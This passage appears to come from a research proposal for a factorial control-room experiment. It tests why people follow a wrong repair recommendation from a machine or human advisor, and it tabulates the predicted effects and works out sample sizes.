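An experiment in a simulated control room could include all the relevant changes. Participants would diagnose faults with help from a source that recommends a repair. They could also read an instrument that is always accurate but takes some skill to interpret, so they might reasonably doubt their own reading. After a run of correct recommendations, the source would recommend one wrong repair, which would conflict with the instrument's reading.

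Researchers would assign five features at random and independently of one another: whether the source is a machine or a person, whether its stated reliability is 90 or 70 per cent, whether the instrument reading is on the screen or behind a click, whether the source's supervisor sees the answer, and whether the source only advises or has been put in charge. A machine can be in charge in the same way as the ordinary man in Milgram's experiment, if the experimenter appoints it before leaving. The accounts predict different effects on the share of people who follow the mistake:

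| Feature | Comparing reliability | Failing to check | Discomfort at disagreeing | Right to command |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine instead of person | No effect | No effect | Fewer follow | No effect if the experimenter appoints both |
| 90 instead of 70 per cent reliable | More follow | More follow, mainly if the reading needs a click | No effect | No effect |
| Reading on the screen | No effect | Far fewer follow | No effect | No effect |
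| Private answer | No effect | No effect | Fewer follow | Fewer follow, if the source is in charge |
| Source in charge | No effect | No effect | No effect | More follow |

Several of these causes could operate at once, and varying features in combination would help separate them. If people follow a source out of discomfort or deference to authority, they should follow it less in private. But if authority is the reason, privacy should matter mainly when the source is in charge. Privacy should also make no difference to people who never opened the reading, because they don't know they disagree with anything. A record of clicks and a question about what the instrument showed would identify these people.

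The researchers should also ask participants how many mistakes they expect from the source and from themselves. Putting a source in charge might make it seem more expert, and the single-phenomenon account could then explain why participants follow it more. If participants expect the same number of mistakes from appointed and unappointed sources but still follow the appointed ones more, that explanation fails.

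Five features with two versions each make 32 combinations, but the group for each combination can be small because every participant contributes to the test of every feature. About 580 people would give an 80 per cent chance of detecting that a feature raises the share who follow the advice from 20 to 30 per cent. Detecting that one feature changes the effect of another by ten percentage points would take roughly 2,300 people, about four times as many. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc recruited 2,854 people for their three experiments.
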